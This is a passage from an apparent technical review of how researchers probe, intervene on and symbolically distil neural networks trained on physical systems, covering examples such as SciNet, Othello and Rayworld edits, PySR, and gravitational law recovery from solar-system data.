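An early example is SciNet, which Iten, Metger and colleagues presented in *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks* (2020). One part of the network compresses a series of observations into a few numbers. Another part uses only those numbers to answer a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time. Training also penalises numbers that carry redundant information. For a damped pendulum, SciNet used two of its three available numbers, which corresponded to the frequency and the damping. Given the positions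 of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, it stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. This Copernican description owed much to an inductive bias, because the network's design allowed the stored numbers to change only by a fixed amount at each step. Angles seen from the Sun fit that restriction better than angles seen from Earth because they change almost steadily.

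Chen, Huang and colleagues went further in *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2022) by working from raw video. They trained a network with a narrow middle layer to predict the next frames, estimated the system's number of independent variables from the geometry of that layer's activations, and trained a second network to compress the activations to that number. For a double pendulum, which has four variables (two angles and two angular velocities), the estimate was about 4.7. The method also gave estimates for systems whose variables nobody knows, such as eight for a lava lamp and 24 for the flames of a fire. Identifying the variables was harder than counting them. Two of the four for the double pendulum corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms, but Chen and colleagues couldn't match the other two with anything they tried. When they restarted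 the training, they got the same number of variables, but the variables were different.

This is expected, for the same reason that $u$ and $v$ predict the containers as well as the two levels do. It is a serious obstacle to a process explanation, because an influence has to act on some particular quantity. An influence on "variable 3" explains nothing until we know what variable 3 is, and a probe is one of the few ways to find out.

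Some variables may also be missing from the network. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) argues that a world model which encodes each frame separately can't be relied on to represent velocity. Its proposed test compares two states with identical positions but reversed velocities. Their single frames look the same, so any encoder that sees only one frame must give both the same latent state. The proposed remedy, TI-JEPA, has a separate channel for velocity, which makes velocity easy to locate, but only because the designers chose that variable in advance.

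## Testing whether a network uses the quantities found in it

A network can carry a quantity that has no effect on its predictions. Suppose the encoder for the two containers passes the predictor $u$, $v$ and a third number that represents the colour of the water, and the predictor multiplies this third number by zero. A probe for colour would score perfectly. You could find the zero by inspecting the weights of such a small network, but in a real network with millions of weights, the practical test is to change the number and see whether the predicted levels change.

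Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that probes can find a quantity in many more places than the network uses it. They studied a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which requires comparing the objects of the two sentences (such as "no bread" and "some bread"). Probes found the result of that comparison at nearly every location they examined, but when they altered the activations, only a few locations affected the answer in the way the comparison should.

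Researchers alter activations mainly by removing a direction, adding one, or copying a value from another run. Measuring the effect on the network's own prediction tests whether the network uses the quantity, whereas measuring the effect on a probe's reading may test very little.

### Removing a direction

1. Take a probe's weights and scale them to length 1. This gives a direction $d$.
2. Run the network up to the chosen layer and subtract the part of the activations that lies along $d$:

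$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

The probe now gives the same reading for every input.

3. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the prediction error with the error of the unaltered network.
4. Repeat with random directions, because deleting almost anything from a network may do some damage.

In the containers, removing colour changes nothing. Removing $v$ sets the gap to zero, so the network predicts equal levels however large the real gap is (50 and 50 when the real levels are 80 and 20). Removing the direction that a probe uses for the level in B turns $u = 100$, $v = 60$ into $u = 80$, $v = 80$, so the network predicts 72 and 8 instead of 74 and 26. The network stores only a sum and a difference, but this large error could wrongly suggest that it stores the level in B. Removal shows that a direction carries information the predictor uses, but it doesn't identify the variable.

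Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, applied this test to small world models that receive positions and velocities instead of video. They simulated 900 sequences of two objects. The objects moved freely in a third of the sequences and collided in another third, and in the rest one object passed out of sight and came back. Each model took eight frames as input and predicted the next eight. They trained three architectures with three random seeds each, and all nine networks predicted better than assuming constant velocity. A probe on their hidden states identified the type of event perfectly.

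Liu and Chen then removed the direction associated with contact and measured the network's error in predicting positions in the frames around a collision. The error rose in all nine networks, by 0.00317 on average. This was 0.00182 more than when they removed a random direction, so a little more than half of the increase was specific to contact. Removing the direction for object permanence (keeping track of an object while it is hidden) also raised the error in all nine networks, by 0.00711, but removing a random direction raised it by 0.00134 more than that. Liu and Chen therefore make a firm claim only for contact.

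The experiment covers only one property, contact, which in Forbus's terms is a condition under which a process starts. The nine networks seem to represent something like this condition, but a larger error doesn't show how they compute a change of motion once it holds.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha d$, and then runs the rest of the network. It can be more informative than removal because the output can be checked against a specific expected result. In the containers example, adding 10 to $v$ widens the gap from 60 to 70, and the network then predicts 78 and 22, the same prediction it makes for real levels of 85 and 15.

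A failure is harder to interpret, because a probe's weights may give the wrong direction in which to change the activations. For example, a network might store the level in A and the sum of the levels in A and B. A probe for the level in B would subtract the first number from the second, so its weights would be −1 and 1. Adding ten times those weights to the stored numbers would lower A by 10 and raise B by 20. Raising B by 10 without changing A requires adding 10 to the sum alone.

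Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, steered the plausibility of events in a small, 12-layer version of VideoMAE. A concept activation vector is a direction taken from a classifier that separates examples of a concept from other examples. Alam trained probes on 216 IntPhys clips to separate possible from impossible events. The best probe, at layer 5, was right 70.1% of the time. Adding five times its direction raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to about 0. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is directly steerable.

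The evidence doesn't support this, because the probability came from the same probe whose weights supplied the direction. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, so adding $\alpha w / \lVert w \rVert$ to $h$ raises that score by exactly $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$. The same procedure would "steer" the colour of the water even if the network made no use of it. Adding the direction at layer 6 or later could not change the score, because the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before layer 6. Alam reports no effect from those additions and takes this as a sign that the relevant representation sits at or before layer 5, but the result would have been the same wherever it sat. Only the additions at layers 0 to 4 were informative, and they showed that the shift persists to layer 5, though less cleanly the more layers it passes through. Alam leaves to future work whether VideoMAE would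 fill in the hidden parts of a clip differently, and the steering of direction in V-JEPA 2 has the same gap.

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) tested how changing activations affects the predictions of Walrus, a large model trained on simulations of fluids and other continuous media. They computed a direction by subtracting its activations on simulations without a physical feature, such as vortices, from those on simulations with it. Adding or subtracting this direction during a new prediction induced or removed the feature in the predicted flow. This is much better evidence of use than a probe's reading. But it concerns a single feature, and the direction includes everything else that differs between the two sets of simulations. A vortex is also a pattern in a flow, so being able to produce one doesn't show which quantities in the model drive which others.

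### Positions that probes can read but not move

The strictest of these experiments requires the network's prediction after an edit to match what a simulator would show after the same edit. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested this in the board game Othello and in Rayworld, a flat world they created in which two discs move at constant velocity. An observer in Rayworld casts 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the disc it hits, or zero if it hits neither. These 128 values form a one-dimensional frame. A transformer with about 25 million parameters receives a series of frames and predicts the next one.

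Brodjian and colleagues moved one disc to a random place in the simulator, altered the network's latent state to match, and compared the network's next predicted frame with the simulator's. In Othello, they changed the colour of one counter and compared the predicted moves with the legal ones. They tried three ways of altering the state. The first makes the smallest change that brings a linear probe's reading to the new position. The second takes a hundred small steps that push a nonlinear probe's reading towards it. The third overwrites the latent state at one layer with the output of what they call an inverse map, a small network trained to produce a whole latent state from the simulator's variables.

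Their score runs from −1, where the prediction matches the unedited world, to +1, where it matches the edited one.

| Environment | Linear probe's score | Edit with linear probe | Edit with nonlinear probe | Edit with inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello without flipping of counters | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
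| Rayworld with smoothly shaded discs | 0.962 | −0.09 | −0.19 | +0.67 |

Every method works in ordinary Othello. In Rayworld, a linear edit can make the probe's output match the new position exactly, which would be a complete success by Alam's measure, but the predicted frame still doesn't match that position. At its best setting, the linear edit reduced the error over the whole frame by 4%, compared with 66% for the inverse map.

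The edits with probes may have failed partly because position was easy to read even without training. A nonlinear probe scored 0.973 on the trained network and 0.945 on an untrained copy with random weights. But this can't fully explain the failure. With smoothly shaded discs, training raised the linear probe's score from 0.62 to 0.96, so the network had learned to make position readable, and the edits still failed.

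The inverse map's success doesn't show that the network uses positions either. When Brodjian and colleagues passed the latent state from each depth directly to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame appeared after three of the eight blocks and most of it after five. The network seems to shift its recent frames along and refine the result, without computing the discs' two-dimensional positions. The inverse map apparently works by inserting the half-finished picture that a disc in the new position would produce. "The disc is here and moving at this speed, so it will be there" would then correctly explain the next frame but be unfaithful to the network's computation.

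The version of Othello without flipping fails for a simpler reason. Under its rules, a counter on a given square has the same colour in every game, so a probe can predict the colour from the square alone. Training doesn't determine what the network should do if the colour is different. The containers have the same problem if the valve is open in every film.

Brodjian and colleagues relate these results to the fact that a network needs to keep only the smallest summary of the past that is enough to predict the future. In Rayworld, a summary in terms of pictures may be enough. To make the network form a richer summary, they rendered each frame from a new viewpoint and gave the network that viewpoint only after it had computed its latent state. In a version with eight rays, the score of the linear edit rose from +0.21 to +0.55 and that of the nonlinear edit from −0.07 to +0.42. The gain was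 smaller with 128 rays. The experiment supports Joseph and colleagues' suspicion that training determines whether a network forms compact variables.

All these edits change the state at a single moment. A transformer rereads the earlier frames at the next step, and those frames don't match the edit. In 32 trials with the inverse map, the score fell from +0.61 to −0.63 after one further step. A direct influence acts over time, so testing one would require an edit that lasts. Brodjian and colleagues made an edit last only by having the network regenerate the earlier frames to match it.

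### Copying a value from another run

An interchange intervention tests a relation between quantities as well as a single quantity. Geiger and colleagues introduce it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. We then run it on 4, 5 and 6, save the activations where we think it stores the first sum, and copy them into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If we are right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

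For the containers, the test goes as follows.

1. Write down the proposed causal model. Let the flow per step be $F = 0.1\,(h_A - h_B)$, measured in centimetres of level. The new levels are $h_A - F$ and $h_B + F$. With 80 and 20, $F$ is 6 and the new levels are 74 and 26.
2. Choose a place in the network that may hold $F$, for instance with a probe.
3. Run the network on a base case, 80 and 20, and on a source case, 60 and 20, where $F$ is 4.
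4. Copy the value at the chosen place from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Work out what the causal model gives for levels of 80 and 20 and a flow of 4. The answer is 76 and 24, as if someone had partly closed the valve.
6. Compare the two results, and repeat with many other pairs.

In the network that stores $u$ and $v$, the flow is a tenth of $v$, so a probe for flow finds $v$ with a perfect score. Copying $v = 40$ into the base run leaves $u$ at 100, and the network predicts 66 and 34. The causal model gave 76 and 24, so the test fails. It fails because no number in this network represents the flow alone: $v$ determines how much water moves, but together with $u$ it also represents how much is in each container to begin with.

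A second network, built like a graph network, keeps both levels, computes a message equal to a tenth of their difference, subtracts the message from A and adds it to B. Copying the message from the source run gives 76 and 24, and the test succeeds. In ordinary use the two networks make identical predictions, and a probe for flow scores 1 on both. Of the tests described so far, only the interchange shows that the second network computes a flow separately. The first network would pass if tested against a different causal model, in which the total stays the same and the gap shrinks by a fifth. There are also proofs that several causal accounts can pass the same test.

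*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the proportion of swaps for which the network and the causal model have the same output. For continuous outputs such as water levels, researchers have to decide how close two values must be to count as the same. In a real network, the flow may be spread over many activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) handles this by rotating the activations into new coordinates, swapping some of those coordinates, and rotating back. Researchers usually train the rotation until the results of the swaps match the causal model's outputs, so they need to test it on swaps not used in training to show that the match isn't a product of the training.

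### Which method does a transformer use?

Liu and Chen, Alam, and Brodjian and colleagues all tested individual quantities. An older study went further and tried to identify a whole calculation. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position and velocity of a weight on a spring (a harmonic oscillator) from the earlier ones. Without friction, the motion obeys

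$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix} = A \begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -\omega^2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $x$ is the position, $v$ is now the velocity, and $\omega$ is larger for a stiffer spring. They considered three textbook methods for computing the state after a time $\Delta t$. A linear multistep method combines the rates of change at several earlier moments and needs the matrix $A\Delta t$. A Taylor expansion adds up powers of that matrix. The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest state by $e^{A\Delta t}$, which gives the exact answer in one go.

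Each method therefore needs a matrix that is neither an input nor an output of the network, which Kantamneni and colleagues call its intermediate. They proposed four criteria for saying that a network uses a method. The hidden states should encode the intermediate. Networks that encode it better should predict better. The intermediate should account for nearly all the variation in some hidden state. Changing the intermediate should change the output in the way the method implies. They regard the third criterion as weak causal evidence, but even this seems to overstate its value, because an activation that encoded only the colour of the water would meet the criterion for colour without affecting any prediction.

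For the fourth criterion, they fitted a map from the intermediate to the hidden state and overwrote the hidden state with the map's output, so the network could use only the information in the intermediate. The outcome was the network's own prediction.

| Frictionless spring | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score for the intermediate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
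| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of a hidden state explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Overwritten networks that still beat guessing | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

"Guessing" here means always predicting the average, which is easy to beat. But Kantamneni and colleagues also changed $\Delta t$ inside the intermediate to see whether the predictions changed to match, and again the matrix exponential worked best. They conclude that the transformers probably use it, though they say other methods may play a part. The other two methods' moderate probe scores seem to be by-products, since artificial hidden states built from $e^{A\Delta t}$ alone produced similar scores.

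The result is fragile. With friction, the matrix exponential explained at most 0.16 of a hidden state, and Kantamneni and colleagues report no success rate for interventions. In a warm-up task, the network only had to infer a multiplier $w$ from pairs of numbers and apply it to a new number. Even there, setting $w$ to a chosen value worked fully in 4 of 25 networks and partly in 5.

If they are right about the frictionless spring, the finding is awkward for anyone hoping to extract a process. The entry $-\omega^2$ in $A$ is the pull of the spring, through which position acts on the rate of change of velocity. This is a direct influence in Forbus's sense. In the matrix exponential,

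$$e^{A\Delta t} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega\Delta t & \tfrac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t \\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t \end{pmatrix},$$

each new value depends on both old ones and the pull no longer has an entry to itself. The factor 0.8 in the container network is the same kind of number, since it equals $e^{-2k\Delta t/S}$ in the notation of the flow equation. A network that works this way computes what the process achieves over a whole step and need not represent the process. A researcher can work back from the exponential to $A$, but that calculation is then the researcher's and not the network's.

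### States that no input produces

An intervention can create activations that the network would never compute from a real input. The experiment may mislead if the network behaves differently on these activations than on natural ones. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods, including interchange, produced such activations. They also proved that swapping individual coordinates between natural activations must sometimes produce an unnatural one, unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

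In the container example, each level can be anything from empty to the rim, whatever the other is, so swapping the level in B between two runs always gives a possible pair. The sum $u$ and the difference $v$ are not independent, so swapping one of them can give an impossible pair. Combining $u = 40$ from a run with levels of 20 and 20 with $v = 60$ from the run with 80 and 20 gives 50 centimetres in A and minus 10 in B. The network will still predict 44 and minus 4, but this reveals little about how it handles water.

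Worse, an unnatural state can seem to confirm a hypothesis. Grant and colleagues built a toy circuit with three units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Natural inputs of class A get a positive score through the first two units, and those of class B get zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B inputs makes the circuit classify them all as A, as hoped. But one of them gets its positive score through the third unit, which no natural input activates. Physics steering in Walrus also relies on a difference between two sets of activations, so it could have the same problem. An edit may also look harmless in the cases tested but change the output in others.

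Grant and colleagues still see a use for interventions. A departure from natural activations has no effect on the output if the later layers don't use it, and whether any other departure matters depends on the claim being made. They advise researchers to report how far the altered activations are from natural ones and to repeat the test in varied contexts. They also trained swaps to stay close to the average of natural activations with the same values. In an artificial task, this training cut the distance from natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and swaps succeeded more than 99% of the time with or without the training. They have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

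Results from Othello suggest that an impossible target isn't always a problem. Changing the colour of one counter often gives a board that no legal game could reach. In the standard game, the linear edit did about as well on unreachable boards (+0.84) as on reachable ones (+0.79). But under a simpler rule for placing counters, the inverse map did worse on unreachable boards (+0.61) than on reachable ones (+0.78).

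With physical systems, the researcher can also often create the altered state, run the network on a recording of it and compare the predictions with those from steering. This is harder to do with sentences. Steering the network's representation of the containers to a gap of 70 should give the same predictions as a film that starts with levels of 85 and 15. A change to the flow alone is harder to check. Levels of 80 and 20 with a flow of 4 require a partly closed valve, and if the valve is fully open in every training film, a film of that state is unlike any the network was trained on.

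## Turning parts of a network into equations

The interchange test for flow works only if someone has already specified that the flow is a tenth of the difference in levels. Such a formula is easy to guess for two containers but not for most systems, so a researcher who has found the part of a network that computes an interaction still has to work out what it computes. One approach is to record that part's inputs and outputs and search for a short formula that gives the same results.

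### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a formula with unknown constants, such as the equation of a straight line, and finds the constants. Symbolic regression also has to find the form of the formula.

Suppose the recorded inputs are the levels in the two containers, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and the recorded outputs are flows. Levels of 80 and 20 give a flow of 6, 60 and 20 give 4, and 30 and 50 give −2. The formula $0.1 \times (h_A - h_B)$ fits all three. A search program stores it as an expression tree, which *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) defines as a structure whose nodes are operators, constants or inputs. The top node of this tree is a multiplication, with the constant 0.1 on one branch and a subtraction on the other, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ sit below the subtraction. The tree has five nodes, while the tree for the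 equivalent formula $0.1\,h_A - 0.1\,h_B$ has seven.

There are too many trees to try them all. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) credits the computer scientist John Koza with the idea of evolving them instead. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely available program that does this. PySR works roughly as follows.

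1. Start with several separate populations of formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas from a population and usually pick the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity.
3. Copy the winner and alter the copy, for instance by turning a minus into a plus, deleting a node or swapping a branch with another formula.
4. After each round, simplify some formulas ($x + x + x$ becomes $3x$) and tune their constants.
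5. From time to time, move formulas between populations.

Throughout the search, PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, which is normally the number of nodes. A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so there has to be some rule for when extra length is worth having. PySR's rule compares each formula $j$ with the next simpler one on the list:

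$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{c_j - c_{j-1}},$$

where the loss is the error and $c$ is the complexity. The highest score wins. The table shows part of a list that Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, obtained from a network trained on simulated particles whose force on each other falls with the square of the distance $r$. Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical separations of two particles, $m_2$ is the mass of the particle exerting the force, and $a$ and $b$ stand for fitted constants. The scores follow from the errors.

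| Nodes | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $a\,\Delta x/r^3 + b$ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | $a\,m_2\,\Delta x/r^3 + b$ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | $a\,m_2(\Delta x + \Delta y)/r^3 + b$ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | $a\,m_2(\Delta x + 0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3 + b$ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | $a\,(m_2 + 0.06)(\Delta x + 0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3 + b$ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

PySR selects the formula with 18 nodes. Its $r^3$ term is correct, since a strength of $1/r^2$ in the direction $\Delta x/r$ gives $\Delta x/r^3$. Adding two more nodes would remove only about 2% of the error. But the choice over the 16-node formula is close, and the score that decides it favors short formulas without using any physics.

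### Why a divided network helps

Symbolic distillation applies this search to a trained network or one of its parts instead of to raw data. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*.

1. Build a network from separate parts, divided in a way that suits the system.
2. Train the whole network on the data.
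3. Run it on examples and record the inputs and outputs of one part.
4. Fit a formula to these records.
5. Put the formula in the place of that part, and refit its constants to the original data. The network approximates the data and the formula approximates the network, so without this step the errors build up.

Searching the data directly would avoid the network altogether, but the search can become impossibly large. In an example that Cranmer and colleagues give, the task is to predict one number $z$ from a series of 100 moments with five measurements each. The true rule applies a function $g$ to each moment, adds up the hundred results and applies a second function $f$ to the total:

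$$z = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{100} g(x_j)\Big).$$

Suppose there are $10^9$ candidate formulas for $g$ and $10^9$ for $f$. A search on the raw data has to test every combination of the two, or $10^{18}$ pairs. If a network with the same division has already learned both functions, the search can test the formulas for each function separately, only $2 \times 10^9$ in total. At a million tests a second, that would take about half an hour, compared with more than 30,000 years for the pairs.

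Nobody measured the outputs of $g$, but the trained network computes values in their place. The saving is possible because the search can fit a formula to these values. The method therefore depends on whether the network's inner function is the one we are looking for.

Cranmer and colleagues also ran Eureqa, an older search program, directly on the raw data for six particles that attract one another. Its formula for the acceleration of particle 2 fits poorly and contains coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6 but not the position of particle 2 itself.

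### When messages are forces

Their networks were graph networks with one node per particle and messages between every pair. Writing $s_i$ for the state of particle $i$ (its position, velocity, mass and charge), $M$ for the network that computes messages and $U$ for the one that updates nodes, the predicted acceleration is

$$a_i = U\Big(s_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} M(s_i, s_j)\Big).$$

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. Each of a particle's neighbours exerts a force on it, and the sum of these forces divided by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. If the messages are the forces, the update only has to divide their sum by the mass.

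Cranmer and colleagues simulated four or eight particles in two and three dimensions under several force laws and trained the networks to predict each particle's acceleration at a single instant. This target matters because acceleration is a rate of change, which is what a direct influence acts on. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained transformers on springs to predict the state after a whole time step.

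Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network. In the standard version, each message has 100 numbers. In the bottleneck version, it has only as many numbers as the force has components, two or three. The L1 version has 100 but adds their average size to the training error, so unhelpful numbers shrink towards zero. The KL version makes each number partly random and adds a penalty for the information it carries. For each version, they took the two or three message numbers that varied most and fitted each as a weighted sum of the true force's components. The table gives $R^2$ for these fits in the two-dimensional simulations.

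| Force law | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| $1/r$ | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| $1/r^2$ | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |

These differences don't show up in prediction accuracy. On springs, the standard, bottleneck and L1 networks had test errors of 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045. On charges, their errors were 49, 50 and 52, even though only the bottleneck network's messages resembled forces. The two container networks with identical predictions and different insides were invented for illustration, but these trained networks also differ inside while predicting about equally well.

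The standard network's messages must contain information about the force despite the score of 0.032, because the network's update has to recover the total force from their sum. This information is probably spread over many of the hundred numbers, and a probe trained on all of them might find it. The fit in the table works in the opposite direction, predicting the message from the force, so it scores well only if the chosen message numbers contain the force and little else. Symbolic regression needs messages like that, because any other content would have to appear in the formula.

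The formulas mostly follow this pattern. Cranmer and colleagues tested four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. PySR recovered the law in all eight cases from the bottleneck networks, in six from the L1 networks (all but the two with charges), in four from the KL networks and in none from the standard networks. They don't explain why the L1 penalty failed with charges. They say that strong inductive biases make reconstruction more likely to succeed, but make no general claim about when it will.

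#### Forces in a different mixture

Even a perfect message is the force only up to a linear transformation. Cranmer and colleagues sketch the reason. Leave mass aside, and suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. With one neighbour, the update turns its message $m_1$ into the true force $f_1$. With a different neighbour, it turns $m_2$ into $f_2$. When both are present, the network adds the messages and the true force is $f_1 + f_2$, so

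$$U(m_1 + m_2) = f_1 + f_2 = U(m_1) + U(m_2).$$

A continuous function with this property must be linear. If the message has as many numbers as the force, the function can also be inverted, and the message is the force, possibly rotated, stretched or reversed in sign. If the network always sums the same number of messages, each message may also include an added constant, because the network can subtract the total of these constants afterwards.

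One formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted for springs comes, after collecting terms, to roughly

$$(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right).$$

The horizontal and vertical parts of the true force are proportional to $\Delta x(1 - 1/r)$ and $\Delta y(1 - 1/r)$. So the law has the right form, but this message number mixes the two parts and has no physical meaning of its own.

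The possible change of sign is the most serious of these for a process explanation. In the container example, the message could be −3 times the flow if the update divided it by −3. The formula for the message would then seem to show that a higher level in A drives water towards A. We can only tell whether an influence is I+ or I− by reading the message and the update together.

The transformation can also depend on the particle that receives the message. The formulas that Tan and colleagues recovered for the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ laws omit the receiving particle's mass, although the true force is proportional to it. The message in these networks is an acceleration, already divided by the receiver's mass, and the update passes it on. A network that sent the force and divided by the mass in the update would make the same predictions. In the containers, a similar choice would arise if A had twice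 the base area of B. The pipe's message could be the flow in litres, which each container then divides by its own area, or it could be the change in level. With litres, the same number appears at both ends, so one can see that no water is lost, whereas with levels, B rises by twice as much as A falls and the formula no longer makes this visible.

Cranmer and colleagues simulated a force that acts only when two particles are more than 2 units apart, and the search returned a formula that begins with the condition $r > 2$, where $r$ is the distance between the particles. This threshold is a limit point in Forbus's sense. It is a single example, though, and the search could find the condition only because the researchers had allowed "if" as an operator.

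#### A law that nobody knew

In these simulations the researchers knew the law beforehand. Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a cosmological simulation with 215,854 clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict from the properties of each clump's neighbours how far the density of matter at that clump exceeds the average. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula.

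They repeated the search without giving the network any masses. The new formula had nearly the same form, but used a neighbour's speed relative to the central clump instead of the neighbour's mass. This makes sense because heavier clumps attract matter more strongly and so speed it up. But the speed is then an effect of the mass, and it appears in the formula where a cause would because the fitting procedure does not distinguish causes from effects.

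In another test they withheld the densest fifth of the clumps. The network's error was 0.063 on the clumps it was trained on and 0.142 on the withheld ones, while the formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. This is encouraging for physics, but the formula can't be computing the same thing as the network if it does better on the withheld clumps, which counts against it as a faithful explanation of the network.

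### Gravity from thirty years of orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, moved from invented particles to the solar system. They used the positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, and trained on the first 30 years. (The positions come from NASA's HORIZONS service, which computes them from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they are far cleaner than telescope readings and already reflect the law that the search was to find.)

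The network received no masses. Instead, each body had one adjustable number that stayed the same throughout, and the network divided the sum of the body's incoming messages by this number to get its acceleration, as in Newton's second law. The network also computed only one message for each pair and applied it to the two bodies with opposite signs, as in Newton's third law. Because the two bodies share one message, the message has to act as a force rather than as either body's acceleration, and the adjustable number has to act as the body's mass.

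After training, the adjustable numbers differed from the true masses by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 recorded messages, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the best score was

$$\vec F = -\frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^3}\,\vec r,$$

The researchers replaced the message network with the formula for Newton's law of gravitation and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average error in the masses to 1.6%. The network's predicted orbits began to drift from the true ones after several months. With the refitted masses, the formula predicted the orbits as well as Newton's law with the correct masses.

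The remaining errors were largest for bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons and barely affect anything else in the data. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration under gravity, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on others. If that pull is negligible, the data hardly constrain the mass.

### Learning the coordinates as well

Cranmer's and Lemos's networks received the position of every object. When the data come from a video or a large array of sensors, the measured numbers may be the wrong variables for a simple law. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) trained a network to learn suitable variables and their equations at the same time.

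For the equations they used sparse regression, which is less flexible than symbolic regression but much faster. The researcher lists candidate terms, for example $1$, $h_A$, $h_B$, $h_A^2$, $h_A h_B$ and $h_B^2$. The method fits the rate of change as a weighted sum of these terms, sets small weights to zero and fits the rest again. For the containers this should leave

$$\frac{dh_B}{dt} = \frac{k}{S}\,h_A - \frac{k}{S}\,h_B.$$

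The variables come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Champion and colleagues trained it to reconstruct well and, at the same time, to make the rates of change of those numbers fit a short equation. Training therefore adjusts the variables to fit the equation, rather than extracting the equation from a finished network.

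One test used the Lorenz system, three equations that describe a chaotic motion, in which small differences in the starting state grow quickly. Champion and colleagues hid its three variables in 128 artificial measurements. The method found equations with seven terms, the same number as the original, but they took the original form only after a further change of variables, which the researchers could choose because they knew the answer. In a second test, on simulated video of a pendulum, five of ten training runs found the correct equation. The method also needed to be given the number of variables and a list of candidate terms in advance, and it needed measurements almost free of noise. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (Ding, 2026) addresses the noise by estimating the measurement error during training, and reports success on the Lorenz system.

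The variables that give the shortest equations may not be the ones that best explain a process, and better measurements would not remove this difficulty. The equations for the two containers have four terms in total when written using the levels, but only one, for the shrinking of $v$, when written using the sum $u$ and the difference $v$. A method that rewards short equations will therefore tend to select $u$ and $v$, and its result will not show water moving from A to B.

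### Pruned messages and new trajectories

SymTorch is a software package that automates distillation for networks written in PyTorch, a common programming library. Tan and colleagues used it to repeat the particle experiments in two dimensions and added a pruning method. This method starts with 100 message numbers and removes those that vary least as training goes on, instead of fixing the message length at the start. Each network ended with two message numbers, so there were eight to explain across the four force laws. Pruning gave the right form of the law for all eight, although one formula lacked the vertical separation and another had a small constant added to the distance. The L1 penalty gave the right form for six, and unrestricted messages for four. These counts use a fairly generous standard, which accepts a formula with only one of the two separations.

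Tan and colleagues present pruning as an advance on the bottleneck because it doesn't require knowing the number of dimensions beforehand. But they describe pruning on a schedule until the messages match the dimension of the system, and it isn't clear how the schedule would stop at the right number of dimensions for a system nobody understands. It would also be good for an independent group to reproduce these results, since Miles Cranmer, the developer of PySR, is an author of all three graph-network studies.

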